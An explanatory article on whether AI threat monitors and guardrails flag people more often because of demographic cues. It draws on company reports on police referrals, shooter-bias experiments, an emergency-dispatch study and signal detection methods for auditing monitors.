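# Demographic cues and false alarms in AI safety monitors and guardrails

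## What do AI threat monitors do, and how could they misjudge people by group?

An AI threat monitor is a classifier or language model that judges whether a user, message or AI agent poses a danger. Chatbot companies use these monitors to check traffic on their services. An alarm can stop a reply or close an account and, in rare cases, lead to police going to someone's home.

Monitors can raise false alarms or miss real threats, and these mistakes may be more common for some groups than for others. Suppose two people type the same angry but harmless message, and one of them has mentioned going to a mosque. If the monitor flags that person more often, the mention itself has counted as evidence of danger. The question is whether monitors in practice raise more false alarms when a case contains a demographic cue, meaning anything that signals membership of a group, such as a name, a dialect,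 a religion or a described race. Psychologists have measured a related tendency in people, called shooter bias. In laboratory tasks, participants choose "shoot" more readily for targets from one group than for otherwise identical targets from another. There are few direct tests of the monitors that companies run, so most of the evidence comes from substitutes, mainly models that anyone can download and general-purpose language models that researchers prompt to act as judges.

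### The kinds of monitor

A guardrail is a model or rule that checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system and can block them. Many guardrails are small language models trained only for this task. Llama Guard, which Meta first released in 2023, takes a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories, such as violent crime or hate, and outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" with the category violated. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, adds a middle label, "controversial", so that an operator can decide separately how to handle borderline material. One version checks each piece of a reply as the chatbot produces it. These models are small enough to run on every message, but they usually have no information beyond the conversation itself.

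An operator can also prompt a general-purpose language model to act as the judge. The prompt contains the policy, the case and a request for a verdict, often with reasons. The operator can change the rules by editing the prompt, whereas a trained classifier might need retraining. This approach uses more computation per case. A large model also draws on extensive background knowledge, which may include associations between particular groups and violence learned from its training text.

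Account-level systems look for violent intent over a longer stretch of behaviour because, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a message can look harmless alone but be part of a worrying pattern across one long conversation or several. The wider view should improve accuracy, but it also means the system can still consider something a user said about their background weeks ago when it assesses today's message.

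AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools, need a different kind of guardrail. An agentic guardrail checks an agent's plans, its tool calls and their results while it works. For example, OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "a separate check" that the company's always-on agents, called dots, face before they act.

Companies combine these tools. OpenAI, for example, lists classifiers, reasoning models (language models that work through intermediate steps before answering), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

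### From a flag to a police report

The fullest public account of what happens after an alarm came from OpenAI in April 2026. If a user writes at length about hurting a former colleague, for example, automated systems flag the conversation. A trained reviewer then considers the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. OpenAI says it includes this step because automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

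The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, send the case on for more detailed human review, or find that the user broke the rules. For offences that OpenAI punishes with a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Only cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the level of risk. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The criteria are deliberately flexible because a person planning an attack may never spell out a target, a means and a time in a chat. This flexibility probably catches some real threats that a checklist would miss, but it also leaves more to judgement, so demographic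 cues could have more influence on the decision. OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police.

Human review offers some protection against a biased classifier, but reviewers see only the cases that automated systems send them. If those systems flag harmless conversations from one group at twice the rate of another, and reviewers dismiss the same share of flags from both groups, the two-to-one ratio remains after review. Reviewers might reduce it by dismissing a larger share of the first group's flags, if the context makes the mistakes obvious. But they see the same names and dialects as the automated systems, and could add a bias of their own.

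OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user appears fixated on violence, and that it may pause the user's account if this happens several times (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026).

In the same announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and did not name the countries or agencies that received the referrals. It also did not disclose how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many users and conversations they came from. The company's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026 and 28 emergency requests for user data from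 governments, but it has no count of OpenAI's own referrals over violence.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. According to Rijo, it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. Even referral counts by country would not show whether the monitoring is biased, because that requires error rates for comparable harmless users in different groups.

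A referral can lead to weeks of detention before any court has ruled. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plans, OpenAI linked to a report about a Brazilian farmer. The authorities accused him of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and then released him with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

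Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a similar process. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Florida. On 26 September 2026 a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. According to the arrest report, Anthropic's platform monitors for key phrases and potentially threatening content. Her statements were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them to law enforcement. Deputies arrested the woman at her home, and court records show a felony charge for a written threat. She later said that she uses AI like a "diary". The case shows that a private chat can lead to an arrest in a few steps, though nothing in the published account suggests that a demographic cue played any part.

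Companies also have strong reasons not to set the threshold for reporting an account too high. Before a person killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI had flagged that person's account and decided not to report it (Mother Jones, 2026).

### The four outcomes of an alarm

A monitor that gives a yes-or-no answer can flag a real threat (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss), flag a harmless case (a false alarm), or correctly let a harmless case pass. The counts below are made-up examples for a service that screens 100,000 accounts.

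| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly threatening | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are truly threatening: 100 out of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of truly threatening cases that the monitor does not flag: 10 out of 100, or 10%.
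- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly threatening: 90 out of 1,089, or about 8%.

Because the base rate is low, about eleven of every twelve people flagged by the monitor in the table are harmless, even though it correctly clears 99% of harmless accounts. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false positive rate, precision equals (1 − *m*)*b* / [(1 − *m*)*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)]. When *b* is tiny, false alarms, the second term in the denominator, far outnumber correct flags unless *f* is tiny too. Real monitors face this problem because planned violence is rare among chatbot users, and human review is one way to deal with it.

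The table can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose the 100,000 accounts are split equally between two groups, with 50 real threats in each, and the monitor misses 10% of the threats in both. If its false positive rate is 0.5% for the first group and 1.5% for the second, it raises about 250 false alarms in the first and about 749 in the second. The total is still 999, so every number in the table stays the same. But a harmless member of the second group is three times as likely to be flagged, and only about one in 18 flags in that group is correct, compared with about one in seven in the first.

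This is why most of the argument about bias is about the false positive rate, which compares harmless people in one group with harmless people in another. Precision is harder to interpret because it also depends on the base rate, so it can differ between two groups even if the monitor's error rates are the same for both.

Under these definitions, OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals counts final alarms. It does not separate hits from false alarms, and there is no total of harmless users to compare it with. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) has a similar limit. It gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, but that total covers breaches of all Anthropic's policies, including the rules on which countries it serves. The total doesn't show whether error rates differ between groups, though at that scale even a small difference could affect a great many people.

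Even with full records, someone would have to decide which cases were real threats, which is harder than it looks in the table. In late November 2026, a South Korean man in his forties, annoyed by one of Claude's answers, wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic passed the message and his user information to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. Officers went to his home to check for explosives or "other hazardous materials", according to New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026). They reportedly found no explosives. The man said he had been swearing in anger, as a joke. The police concluded that he posed no danger and closed the matter on the spot, as 김 reported in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (2026).

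The alarm was correct if "threatening" means that the words contain a threat, but false if it means that the person was likely to do harm. Anyone comparing error rates between groups must use the same definition for all of them, because with a loose definition a labeler could call the same outburst a joke from one user and a threat from another.

### How a demographic cue enters a case

People do not usually state their race or religion when they sign up for a chatbot, so a monitor that reacts to group membership has to pick it up from the material it reviews. This can happen in several ways.

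- The user states an identity, often because it bears on the question: a student asks how to answer classmates who joke about her being Muslim.
- The user writes in a dialect, such as African American English. The user has declared nothing, but grammar and spelling carry the cue.
- The case contains a telling name, perhaps in an account profile, under a pasted email or in a customer record that an agent opens.
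- The user describes another person, by race, accent or dress: a man in a turban has been photographing the railway station.

These cues could cause errors in different ways. A stated identity puts a group word into the text, and a classifier may respond to that word alone if its training examples often paired it with abuse or violence. With dialect, the monitor may misread the message, for example by taking an idiom literally. Both errors flag harmless users, but they need different fixes. Names allow a cleaner test because they almost never change what a message means. If swapping one name for another changes the verdict, the demographic cue is the most likely cause.

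It is sometimes reasonable for a verdict to depend on identity. A slur can be an insult from an outsider but a friendly word between members of the group, so a monitor that ignored the speaker altogether would get some of those cases wrong. A change of verdict needs explaining when the demographic cue has no bearing on the danger.

### Who is under judgement

Monitors sometimes judge someone or something other than the user, and the evidence on bias differs depending on who or what they judge.

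Account bans and police referrals target the person who wrote the message. To test these decisions for bias, a researcher needs versions of the same message that seem to come from different groups, such as one in standard English and one in a dialect, without any change in meaning. This is easy when the writer's identity is stated, since the researcher can add it in one sentence, but hard with a dialect because translation may change the tone.

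In other cases the judgement concerns the person or group written about. A user may ask an assistant whether the stranger outside looks dangerous, and a bad answer harms the stranger, who is not part of the conversation and cannot appeal. Researchers can use the psychologists' method of keeping the scene fixed and changing the person in it. When a message merely mentions a group, a false alarm harms the writer whose message the guardrail blocks, and that writer may well belong to the group. Researchers test for this kind of over-flagging with harmless sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

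Monitors can also judge the actions of an AI agent. The agent has no race or religion, but the people it works for and the people in the files it handles do. If a guardrail halts an agent's payment more often when the customer has an Arabic name, the alarm is formally about the agent's action, but the customer doesn't get the money.

A model that does well on one of these may still do badly on another. For example, it could treat strangers in a described scene even-handedly and still misread a dialect. The evidence about writers is the most relevant to the referrals that OpenAI and Anthropic make to the police.

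## What did the shooter-bias experiments find in people?

Interest in shooter bias grew after police in New York killed Amadou Diallo, a 22-year-old immigrant from West Africa, in February 1999. Diallo was standing in the doorway of his building when four officers ordered him to freeze. He was unarmed, but when he reached into his pocket, they fired 41 shots. Researchers can't tell from a single case whether the officers would have waited longer for a white man, but they can present a similar decision many times in a laboratory and vary the person's race.

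### The two main tasks

The psychologist Keith Payne introduced the weapon identification task in 2001. Participants see a Black or white man's face, then a fifth of a second later a picture of a gun or a hand tool. They have to ignore the face and press a key for "gun" or "tool". Payne's participants recognised guns faster after a Black face and tools faster after a white one. In a second experiment, with a limit of half a second, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face. In *Towards a Process-level Understanding of Correspondence among Indirect Measures of Racial Threat*, Laukenmann and Calanchini later gave a version of the task to 372 students in California. The students misidentified 14% of the objects, and their mistakes showed the same racial pattern.

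The first-person shooter task is closer to the decision the police faced with Diallo. Correll, Park and colleagues built it as a simple video game in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002). The player sees one or more empty scenes, such as a park or a train station, and then a man appears in the last one. He holds either a gun or a harmless object (a can, camera, phone or wallet), and the player presses "shoot" or "don't shoot". There are 80 trials, 20 for each combination of the man's race and the type of object.

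Players win 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. They lose 20 for shooting an unarmed man and 40 for failing to shoot an armed one. These payoffs make it sensible to shoot when unsure, but they are the same for Black and white targets, so they give no reason to treat them differently.

Correll and colleagues first gave 40 students 850 milliseconds per decision. The students made mistakes on only about 4% of trials, and the bias appeared mainly in their speed. On average, they shot armed Black men after 544 milliseconds and armed white men after 554. They took 623 milliseconds to decide not to shoot unarmed white men and 634 for unarmed Black men.

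The researchers then cut the time limit to 630 milliseconds for a new group of students and analyzed data from 39 of them. The difference in speed disappeared, but a difference in errors appeared. The students shot about 16% of the unarmed Black men and 12% of the unarmed white men. They failed to shoot about 7% of the armed Black men and 12% of the armed white men. In the terms used for threat monitors, the students had a higher false positive rate for Black targets and a higher miss rate for white ones.

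Correll and colleagues analysed these errors with signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity from the criterion. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a judge tells threats from harmless cases, and the criterion (c) is how much evidence the judge needs before shooting. The students could tell a gun from a phone about equally well whether the target was Black (d′ = 2.48) or white (d′ = 2.47), but they needed less evidence to shoot Black targets (c = −0.24) than white ones (c = 0.03).

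The evidence for a difference in criterion is stronger than the evidence for a difference in false alarms. Six of the pictures, including one of an unarmed Black man whom more than 90% of the students shot, caused far more errors than the rest. The researchers left these six out of the main analysis. When the six were included, the students' tendency to shoot more unarmed Black men was no longer statistically significant, but the other results held.

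### Police officers and civilians

Students playing a game may behave differently from people who train with guns. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) compared 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 civilians recruited at Denver's motor vehicle offices.

With 850 milliseconds to respond, all three groups showed the bias in speed, and it was no smaller in the officers than in the civilians. But only the civilians set a clearly lower criterion for shooting Black targets than white targets. The difference was weaker and not statistically significant in the Denver officers, and the national officers showed none. Officers were better than civilians at telling armed from unarmed men.

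In a second comparison, with 31 officers, 45 civilians and the shorter limit of 630 milliseconds, civilians again set a lower criterion for Black targets and officers again showed no bias. But the evidence that police and civilians differ in bias is weaker than these results suggest. The overall test of whether the race gap in the criterion varied between the groups was not significant in the larger experiment and was borderline in the smaller one (p = .059).

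Correll and colleagues suspected that training explained the officers' results, so they had 58 students play the game twice a day on two days, 48 hours apart. On each day, the bias in the criterion was present in the first round and gone by the second round. The bias in speed did not change. Practice seems to help people override a first reaction without removing it, but the benefit of fifteen minutes of practice had worn off by the second day. Denver recruits, by comparison, spend 72 hours in practical weapons training.

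Other studies of police officers had conflicting results. Sim and colleagues (2013) found that officers from special units set a lower criterion for shooting Black targets than white ones, and that this bias was larger than in patrol officers or civilians. Cox and colleagues (2014) found no racial bias among officers on any measure. Many of these samples were small, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance.

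### The same task with Arab targets

Most of this research concerns Black and white men in the United States. *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians* (Stelter, Essien and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the bias extends to Arab men in Germany. The participants were civilians and students at a police academy in Hamburg, many of whom already had police experience.

In the researchers' first experiment, 230 police students and 100 civilians had 630 milliseconds per decision and showed no shooter bias in speed, errors or criterion. In the second, 134 police students and 156 civilians had 850 milliseconds and showed a bias on all three measures, which was about the same size in both groups. Another 191 civilians, who took part online with the longer limit, produced closely matching results.

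The longer limit may have brought the bias out, but so may other changes the researchers made at the same time. In the later experiments they used only the faces that people had rated as most typically Arab or white, and they corrected a programming error that had made the mix of targets uneven.

With the longer limit, participants failed to shoot 6% of armed Arab men and 10% of armed white men. The false alarm rate, the share of unarmed men they shot, was 11% for both groups. Participants had a lower criterion for shooting Arab targets, but they were also slightly better at telling whether an Arab man was armed, and for unarmed men the two effects roughly cancelled out. A lower criterion for one group therefore does not guarantee more false alarms about that group, so an auditor has to count false alarms directly.

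The table shows the criterion in each of these experiments. "Cued group" means Black targets in the American studies and Arab targets in the German one.

| Participants | Time limit | c, cued group | c, white targets | Lower criterion for cued group? | Bias in speed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (Correll and colleagues, 2002) | 850 ms | −0.17 | −0.09 | Yes | Yes |
| Students (same study) | 630 ms | −0.24 | 0.03 | Yes | No |
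| Denver civilians (Correll and colleagues, 2007) | 850 ms | −0.09 | −0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| Denver officers (same study) | 850 ms | −0.03 | 0.01 | Borderline | Yes |
| National officers (same study) | 850 ms | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
| Denver civilians (same study) | 630 ms | −0.30 | −0.19 | Yes | No |
| Denver officers (same study) | 630 ms | −0.07 | −0.12 | No | No |
| German police and civilians (Stelter and colleagues) | 630 ms | −0.16 | −0.14 | No | No |
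| German police and civilians (same study) | 850 ms | −0.05 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |

Mekawi and Bresin's 2015 meta-analysis pooled 42 studies of the shooter task. According to Stelter and colleagues, it showed that the size of the bias varied with regional gun laws, and that changing the time limit affected the bias in speed but not in errors. The second finding counts against a common assumption, which the 2002 results seemed to support, that a shorter limit moves the bias from speed into errors.

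### Why would race affect the decision?

Correll and colleagues attributed their 2002 results to a stereotype in American culture that links Black men with violence. Anyone who has absorbed the stereotype may use it to interpret an unclear object, even if they reject it. Two of their findings fit this explanation. Among 45 students, the bias in speed was larger in those who thought that white Americans in general see Black people as violent (r = .37), but it was unrelated to the students' own prejudice or beliefs. When the researchers tested 25 Black and 21 white adults at bus stations, malls and food courts in Denver, both groups showed the bias in speed to the same degree.

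Brain recordings add some support. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Police Officer's Dilemma* page, participants' brains respond differently to Black and white targets about 230 milliseconds after the target appears, and people with a larger difference show more bias in the game.

Later studies, though, found at most a weak link between the bias and individual beliefs. In the 2007 study, awareness of the cultural stereotype no longer predicted the bias, but among civilians, personal belief in the stereotype weakly predicted it. Stelter and colleagues found no correlation between the bias and questionnaire measures of stereotypes, attitudes to Islam, contact with Muslims or dehumanisation. The meta-analysis found only very small correlations with stereotypes and beliefs. A shared cultural association could still bias everyone in the same direction, but these studies give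 little reason to think that a questionnaire can identify the most biased people.

In Payne's explanation, a participant has control with probability *C* and responds correctly based on the object. When control fails, the participant says "gun" with probability *A*, which can depend on the face. The chance of calling a tool a gun is therefore (1 − *C*) × *A*.

In Laukenmann and Calanchini's estimates for the weapon identification task, *C* was 0.75, and *A* was 0.54 after a Black face and 0.46 after a white one. With these values, the model predicts that participants mistake a tool for a gun 13.5% of the time after a Black face and 11.5% after a white one. If time pressure lowered *C* to 0.5 and left *A* unchanged, the figures would be 27% and 23%, so the gap would double even though the underlying association was no stronger.

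Experiments support this account. Payne, Lambert and Jacoby (2002), in *Best laid plans*, found that requiring fast responses increased the effect of stereotypes because it weakened participants' ability to respond to the object itself. Payne (2005), in *Conceptualizing Control in Social Cognition*, found that automatic bias was more likely to affect the behavior of people with poor executive control, meaning they were worse at directing attention and holding back a response. Participants may have misidentified objects they had seen correctly. Payne told Ohio State News, in *Whites more likely to misidentify tools as guns*, that participants in one such experiment knew perfectly well what they had seen, but "that knowledge broke down under the time pressures".

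*Best laid plans* also found that drawing attention to race increased the bias, whether participants intended to use race or to avoid using it. A warning against using race may therefore not fix the problem.

Another explanation is that participants gradually accumulate noisy information about the object and respond when enough of it points to "gun" or "not a gun". Race could put them closer to one answer before they start, or it could bias how they interpret each new piece of information. Either would make people faster to shoot an armed Black man and slower to decide not to shoot an unarmed one, as in the 2002 experiment. This account is compatible with the others, since a stereotype could cause the biased interpretation and a short deadline would leave less time to correct it by looking closely at the object.

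The stereotype explanation is the easiest to apply to an AI monitor, since language models may learn similar associations in training. Control under time pressure has no obvious equivalent in a classifier that runs the same computation on every message.

### How far can the results be trusted?

The most direct challenge to the key-press experiments comes from Lois James and colleagues, who tested police officers in simulators and found that the officers were slower to shoot Black suspects. If officers behave this way in more realistic conditions, the key-press experiments could be misleading about the police behavior they were meant to help explain.

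Officers in a simulator may be careful because they know that researchers could be looking at race. The 2007 study gives some sign of such worries, since several officers refused to answer questions about their racial attitudes and others told the researchers they wouldn't answer honestly. But officers in that study had the same reason to be careful in the shooting game, and they still responded faster to armed Black men. It is plausible that a simulator leaves enough time for caution to take effect and 850 milliseconds does not. If so, the bias depends heavily on the setting, and nobody can assume that officers who show it in a fast game will show it on patrol.

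Another objection is that people's bias on one task barely predicts their bias on another, though it should if the tasks measure the same bias. Earlier research found correlations of only .02 to .16 between the bias estimates from three such tasks. Laukenmann and Calanchini suspected that differences in pictures and time limits partly explained these low correlations. They therefore gave the same people the weapon identification task, the shooter task and the Implicit Association Test (a sorting task that measures how closely people link a group with an idea), with the same pictures and time limits in all three.

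The weapon and shooter tasks still correlated only weakly in the raw errors (r = .18). The correlation rose to .38 when the researchers used Payne's model to separate bias from general accuracy, though the plausible range was wide, from .09 to .66. Neither task correlated with the Implicit Association Test, but all three showed about the same size of bias on average. The tasks therefore detect bias in a group of people fairly well but are poor at measuring how biased any one person is. That is less of a problem for comparisons between groups of targets, which need only the average.

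It is harder to tell whether the results carry over to real police encounters. In the game, half of the men are armed, the player can't talk to them or take cover, and nobody gets hurt. Payne notes that real encounters are much more complex. His participants could see the object clearly, but an officer in the dark may not, so distorted perception could add to the mistakes. Records of real shootings avoid this artificiality, but they don't isolate officers' decisions. Correll and colleagues cite American figures from 2001 showing that Black suspects were about five times as likely as white suspects, relative to population, to be killed by police. That gap also reflects differences in crime, neighbourhood and how often police meet people from each group.

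### Emergency dispatchers in Columbus

*Coding Bias*, a preliminary draft by Pandey (2024), looked for bias in real decisions about danger made by staff at the emergency call centre in Columbus, Ohio. These workers never see the person they are judging. They listen to a caller, type a summary and choose one of about 130 codes for the incident, often within seconds. Their task is closer to an AI monitor's than the shooting game is, because they judge a threat from someone's words.

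The code determines the police response. "Person with a gun" calls for at least two officers, one trained with a shotgun or rifle, plus a sergeant and a helicopter. "Suicide attempt" calls for two officers, one trained in crisis intervention. When a suicidal person may have a gun, either code can seem reasonable.

Pandey selected calls that potentially involved a gun from records of 5.4 million calls between 2015 and 2023. The call-takers' summaries often gave the race of the person involved. Pandey recorded the race, deleted it from the text, and used a language model and a clustering algorithm to sort the summaries into 275 groups of similar incidents. Pandey then compared calls about white people with similarly described calls about non-white people (including Hispanic people), after accounting for police precinct and year.

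In domestic conflicts with a gun threat, staff chose "person with a gun" 9.6 percentage points more often when the person was not white, about a third above the rate for white people. In behavioural health crises the gap was 6.2 points, or 29%. For other incidents, such as public disturbances, it was only 1.5 points, or about 4%. The bias was largest where a milder code, such as "domestic dispute" or "mental health", also fitted the situation.

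Pandey's method could overstate the bias, because call-takers may have heard details that justified a different code but didn't write them down. It could also understate the bias. If call-takers write more alarming summaries about non-white people, the method compares those calls with more serious incidents and misses part of the bias. Many records give no race, in some cases because the call-taker saw little risk and didn't ask. The outcomes that Pandey compares also don't include whether anyone found a gun, so the gap could come from false alarms about non-white people, from real guns that staff played down when the person was white, or from both.

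The choice of code may also affect what the police do when they arrive. In domestic conflicts with a gun threat, officers were 1.5 percentage points (about 14%) more likely to make an arrest when the person was not white. Pandey found no racial difference in what officers did on other kinds of call. The difference in arrests was no longer statistically significant once Pandey accounted for the dispatch decisions, which Pandey treats as suggestive, not as proof that the code caused the arrests.

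## How can bias be told apart from poor judgement?

Suppose a monitor flags 20% of the harmless messages from one group of users and 10% of those from another. It may be too quick to flag the first group's messages, or it may be worse at understanding them, perhaps because its training text contained little of that group's dialect. The false positive rates alone fit both explanations. Researchers can often separate the two with signal detection theory, which Correll and colleagues used to analyse the shooting game. This also requires the hit rate, which is one minus the miss rate.

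### From evidence to a verdict

The theory treats every judgement as a noisy measurement. Each case gives the judge some amount of evidence of danger, which for a classifier is the score it computes. Threatening cases tend to score higher than harmless ones, but both kinds vary, so someone joking about burning down the office may score higher than someone calmly planning to do it. On a graph, the scores form two overlapping humps, one for harmless cases and one further to the right for threatening cases.

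The monitor flags every case whose evidence scores above a cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of the harmless hump above the cut-off, and the hit rate is the share of the threatening hump above it. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. As Stanislaw and Todorov explain in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999), the only way to get more hits and fewer false alarms at once is to reduce the overlap between the humps.

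If both humps are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, two formulas describe the monitor's performance:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. At zero, the monitor cannot distinguish threats from harmless cases. The criterion (c) is the distance from the cut-off to the point where the two curves cross. A negative value means the monitor tends to flag cases, and a positive value means it tends to let them pass. Some papers omit the minus sign in the second formula, which reverses the meaning of positive and negative values.

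Neither formula uses the base rate, so an auditor can test equal numbers of threatening and harmless cases without distorting these measures, although doing so would distort precision.

### Three groups and two problems

Here are made-up results for one monitor and three groups of users.

| Group | Hit rate | False positive rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| B | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
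| C | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |

The monitor flags harmless people in groups B and C at twice the rate it does in group A. In group B, it distinguishes threats from harmless cases almost as well as in group A, but it flags everything more readily, so it also catches more of the real threats. In group C, it is less accurate but has no bias toward or against flagging, so it both raises more false alarms and misses more threats than in group A.

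An operator could set a different cut-off for each group to get a false positive rate of 10% in all of them, though whether it should treat people differently in this way is a separate question. Raising the cut-off for group B would lower the hit rate from 95% to about 89%, close to the figure for group A. Doing the same for group C would lower the hit rate from 80% to about 66%, so the monitor would miss a third of the real threats. Group C needs a monitor that is better at distinguishing its harmless messages from real threats, which might mean training on more examples of its dialect. The low d′ does not excuse the false alarms, since a harmless user in group C is no better off than one in group B.

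Stanislaw and Todorov give an example from industry of why the diagnosis matters. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their criterion changes. Remedies for a changed criterion would fail if the inspectors were losing sensitivity instead.

Overall accuracy does not separate bias from poor judgement. With equal numbers of threatening and harmless cases, the monitor in the table is right 90% of the time for group A and 87.5% for group B. Most of the change is in the criterion, although the lower accuracy looks like slightly worse judgement. Wixted (2026) gives a more extreme example in *Signal Detection Theory*, where two people take a memory test and one gets 84% right and the other 74%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the second person says "yes" far more readily.

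### What the criterion cannot show

A lower c can result from higher scores as well as from a lower cut-off, so it doesn't prove that the monitor requires less evidence against one group. Suppose a monitor's scores average 0 for harmless messages and 2.56 for threatening ones, with a cut-off at 1.28, which gives the rates for group A. If any mention of a mosque adds 0.4 to the score and the cut-off stays the same, the monitor flags 19% of the harmless messages that mention a mosque and 95% of the threatening ones, and c is −0.4. The operator would get identical results by leaving the scores alone and lowering the cut-off to 0.88 for users who mention a mosque.

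If a classifier applies the same fixed cut-off to everyone, any group difference in the criterion c must come from its scores. A general-purpose language model that answers "threat" or "no threat" has no cut-off that anyone can look up, so its verdicts alone can't show whether a demographic cue changed its assessment of the message or the amount of evidence it needed.

Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, used the Müller-Lyer illusion to demonstrate the problem. In this illusion, a line looks longer or shorter depending on the direction of the tails at its ends. They simulated observers who saw lines of 5 or 7 centimetres as 13% longer or shorter than they were, and who called a line "long" if it looked longer than 6 centimetres. The bias was entirely in perception, yet it changed c and did not change d′. They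 got similar values when they simulated a biased decision rule instead.

The shooter-bias experiments have the same ambiguity. According to *Modeling Decision Processes in the Use of Lethal Force* (Harder, 2020), signal detection analyses attribute the effect of race to the criterion, the threshold for deciding to shoot, while models that also use response times attribute it to how people accumulate evidence about the object.

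A difference in d′ can also be misleading. A cue might raise the scores of harmless cases only, for instance because real threats already score close to the maximum, and this would bring the two sets of scores closer together. If it pushed group A's false positive rate up to 20% and left its hit rate at 90%, d′ would fall to 2.12 and c to −0.22. Much of the effect would look like poor judgement, though it came from a learned association between a group and danger.

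### What raw scores add

An auditor who can see the monitor's scores as well as its verdicts can resolve much of this by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group. The curve plots the hit rate against the false positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen threatening case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the three groups in the table, the areas would be 0.965, 0.961 and 0.883, which means the monitor's judgement is worse only for group C.

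However, a group's ROC curve doesn't change if a cue adds the same amount to every score in the group, because the ranking of cases stays the same. To detect such a shift, the auditor has to compare scores within minimal pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ only in the cue. If mentioning a mosque raises the scores of harmless and threatening messages about equally, the effect is the same as lowering the cut-off, but if it raises only the scores of harmless messages, the two kinds become harder to tell apart.

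Many models give a probability as their score. Probabilities have little room to move near 0 and 1, so comparing odds is better. A rise from 50% to 67% looks much bigger than a rise from 98% to 99%, but both roughly double the odds that the message is a threat.

Scores also reveal shifts too small to change a verdict. If the cut-off is 50%, a cue that moves a message from 10% to 40% changes nothing for that user, but the same shift would change the verdict on a borderline message. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) describes an audit method that uses the model's probabilities to make this kind of comparison. The method also swaps the order of the answer options, because how an auditor presents a question can affect the answer as much as the demographic term does.

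*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) reports pilot work showing that verdicts alone can mislead. Four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None labelled more than 16% of the AI-written messages as AI, so all four appeared to be poor at the task. But the models also rated their confidence. Ratings from Claude Opus 4.6 gave areas under the curve between 0.69 and 0.90, so the model had useful information, and a different cut-off would have caught many more of the AI messages. For GPT-5.4-mini, the smallest model, the areas were between 0.20 and 0.34. It tended to rank the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones, a problem that changing the cut-off can't fix.

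Researchers can partly separate bias from poor judgement using yes-or-no answers if they have an independent measure of how strong the evidence is in each case. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) plots how often a model answers "yes" against such a measure. The slope of the curve stands in for d′, and the point where the model switches from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" stands in for c. Plotting a separate curve for each group would show how much stronger the evidence had to be for a monitor to flag one group than another. The switching points would not show what caused that difference. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* makes the same point about animal experiments, where a single response curve cannot separate a bias in perception from a bias in the decision.

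The companies that run threat monitors can make all these comparisons, at least for the classifiers in their systems, but outside researchers generally can't, because they see only the verdicts and often don't see even those.

### Calculating the measures in practice

In a small test, a monitor may catch every threat or raise no false alarms, giving a rate of 100% or 0%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 each to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the numbers of threatening and harmless cases.

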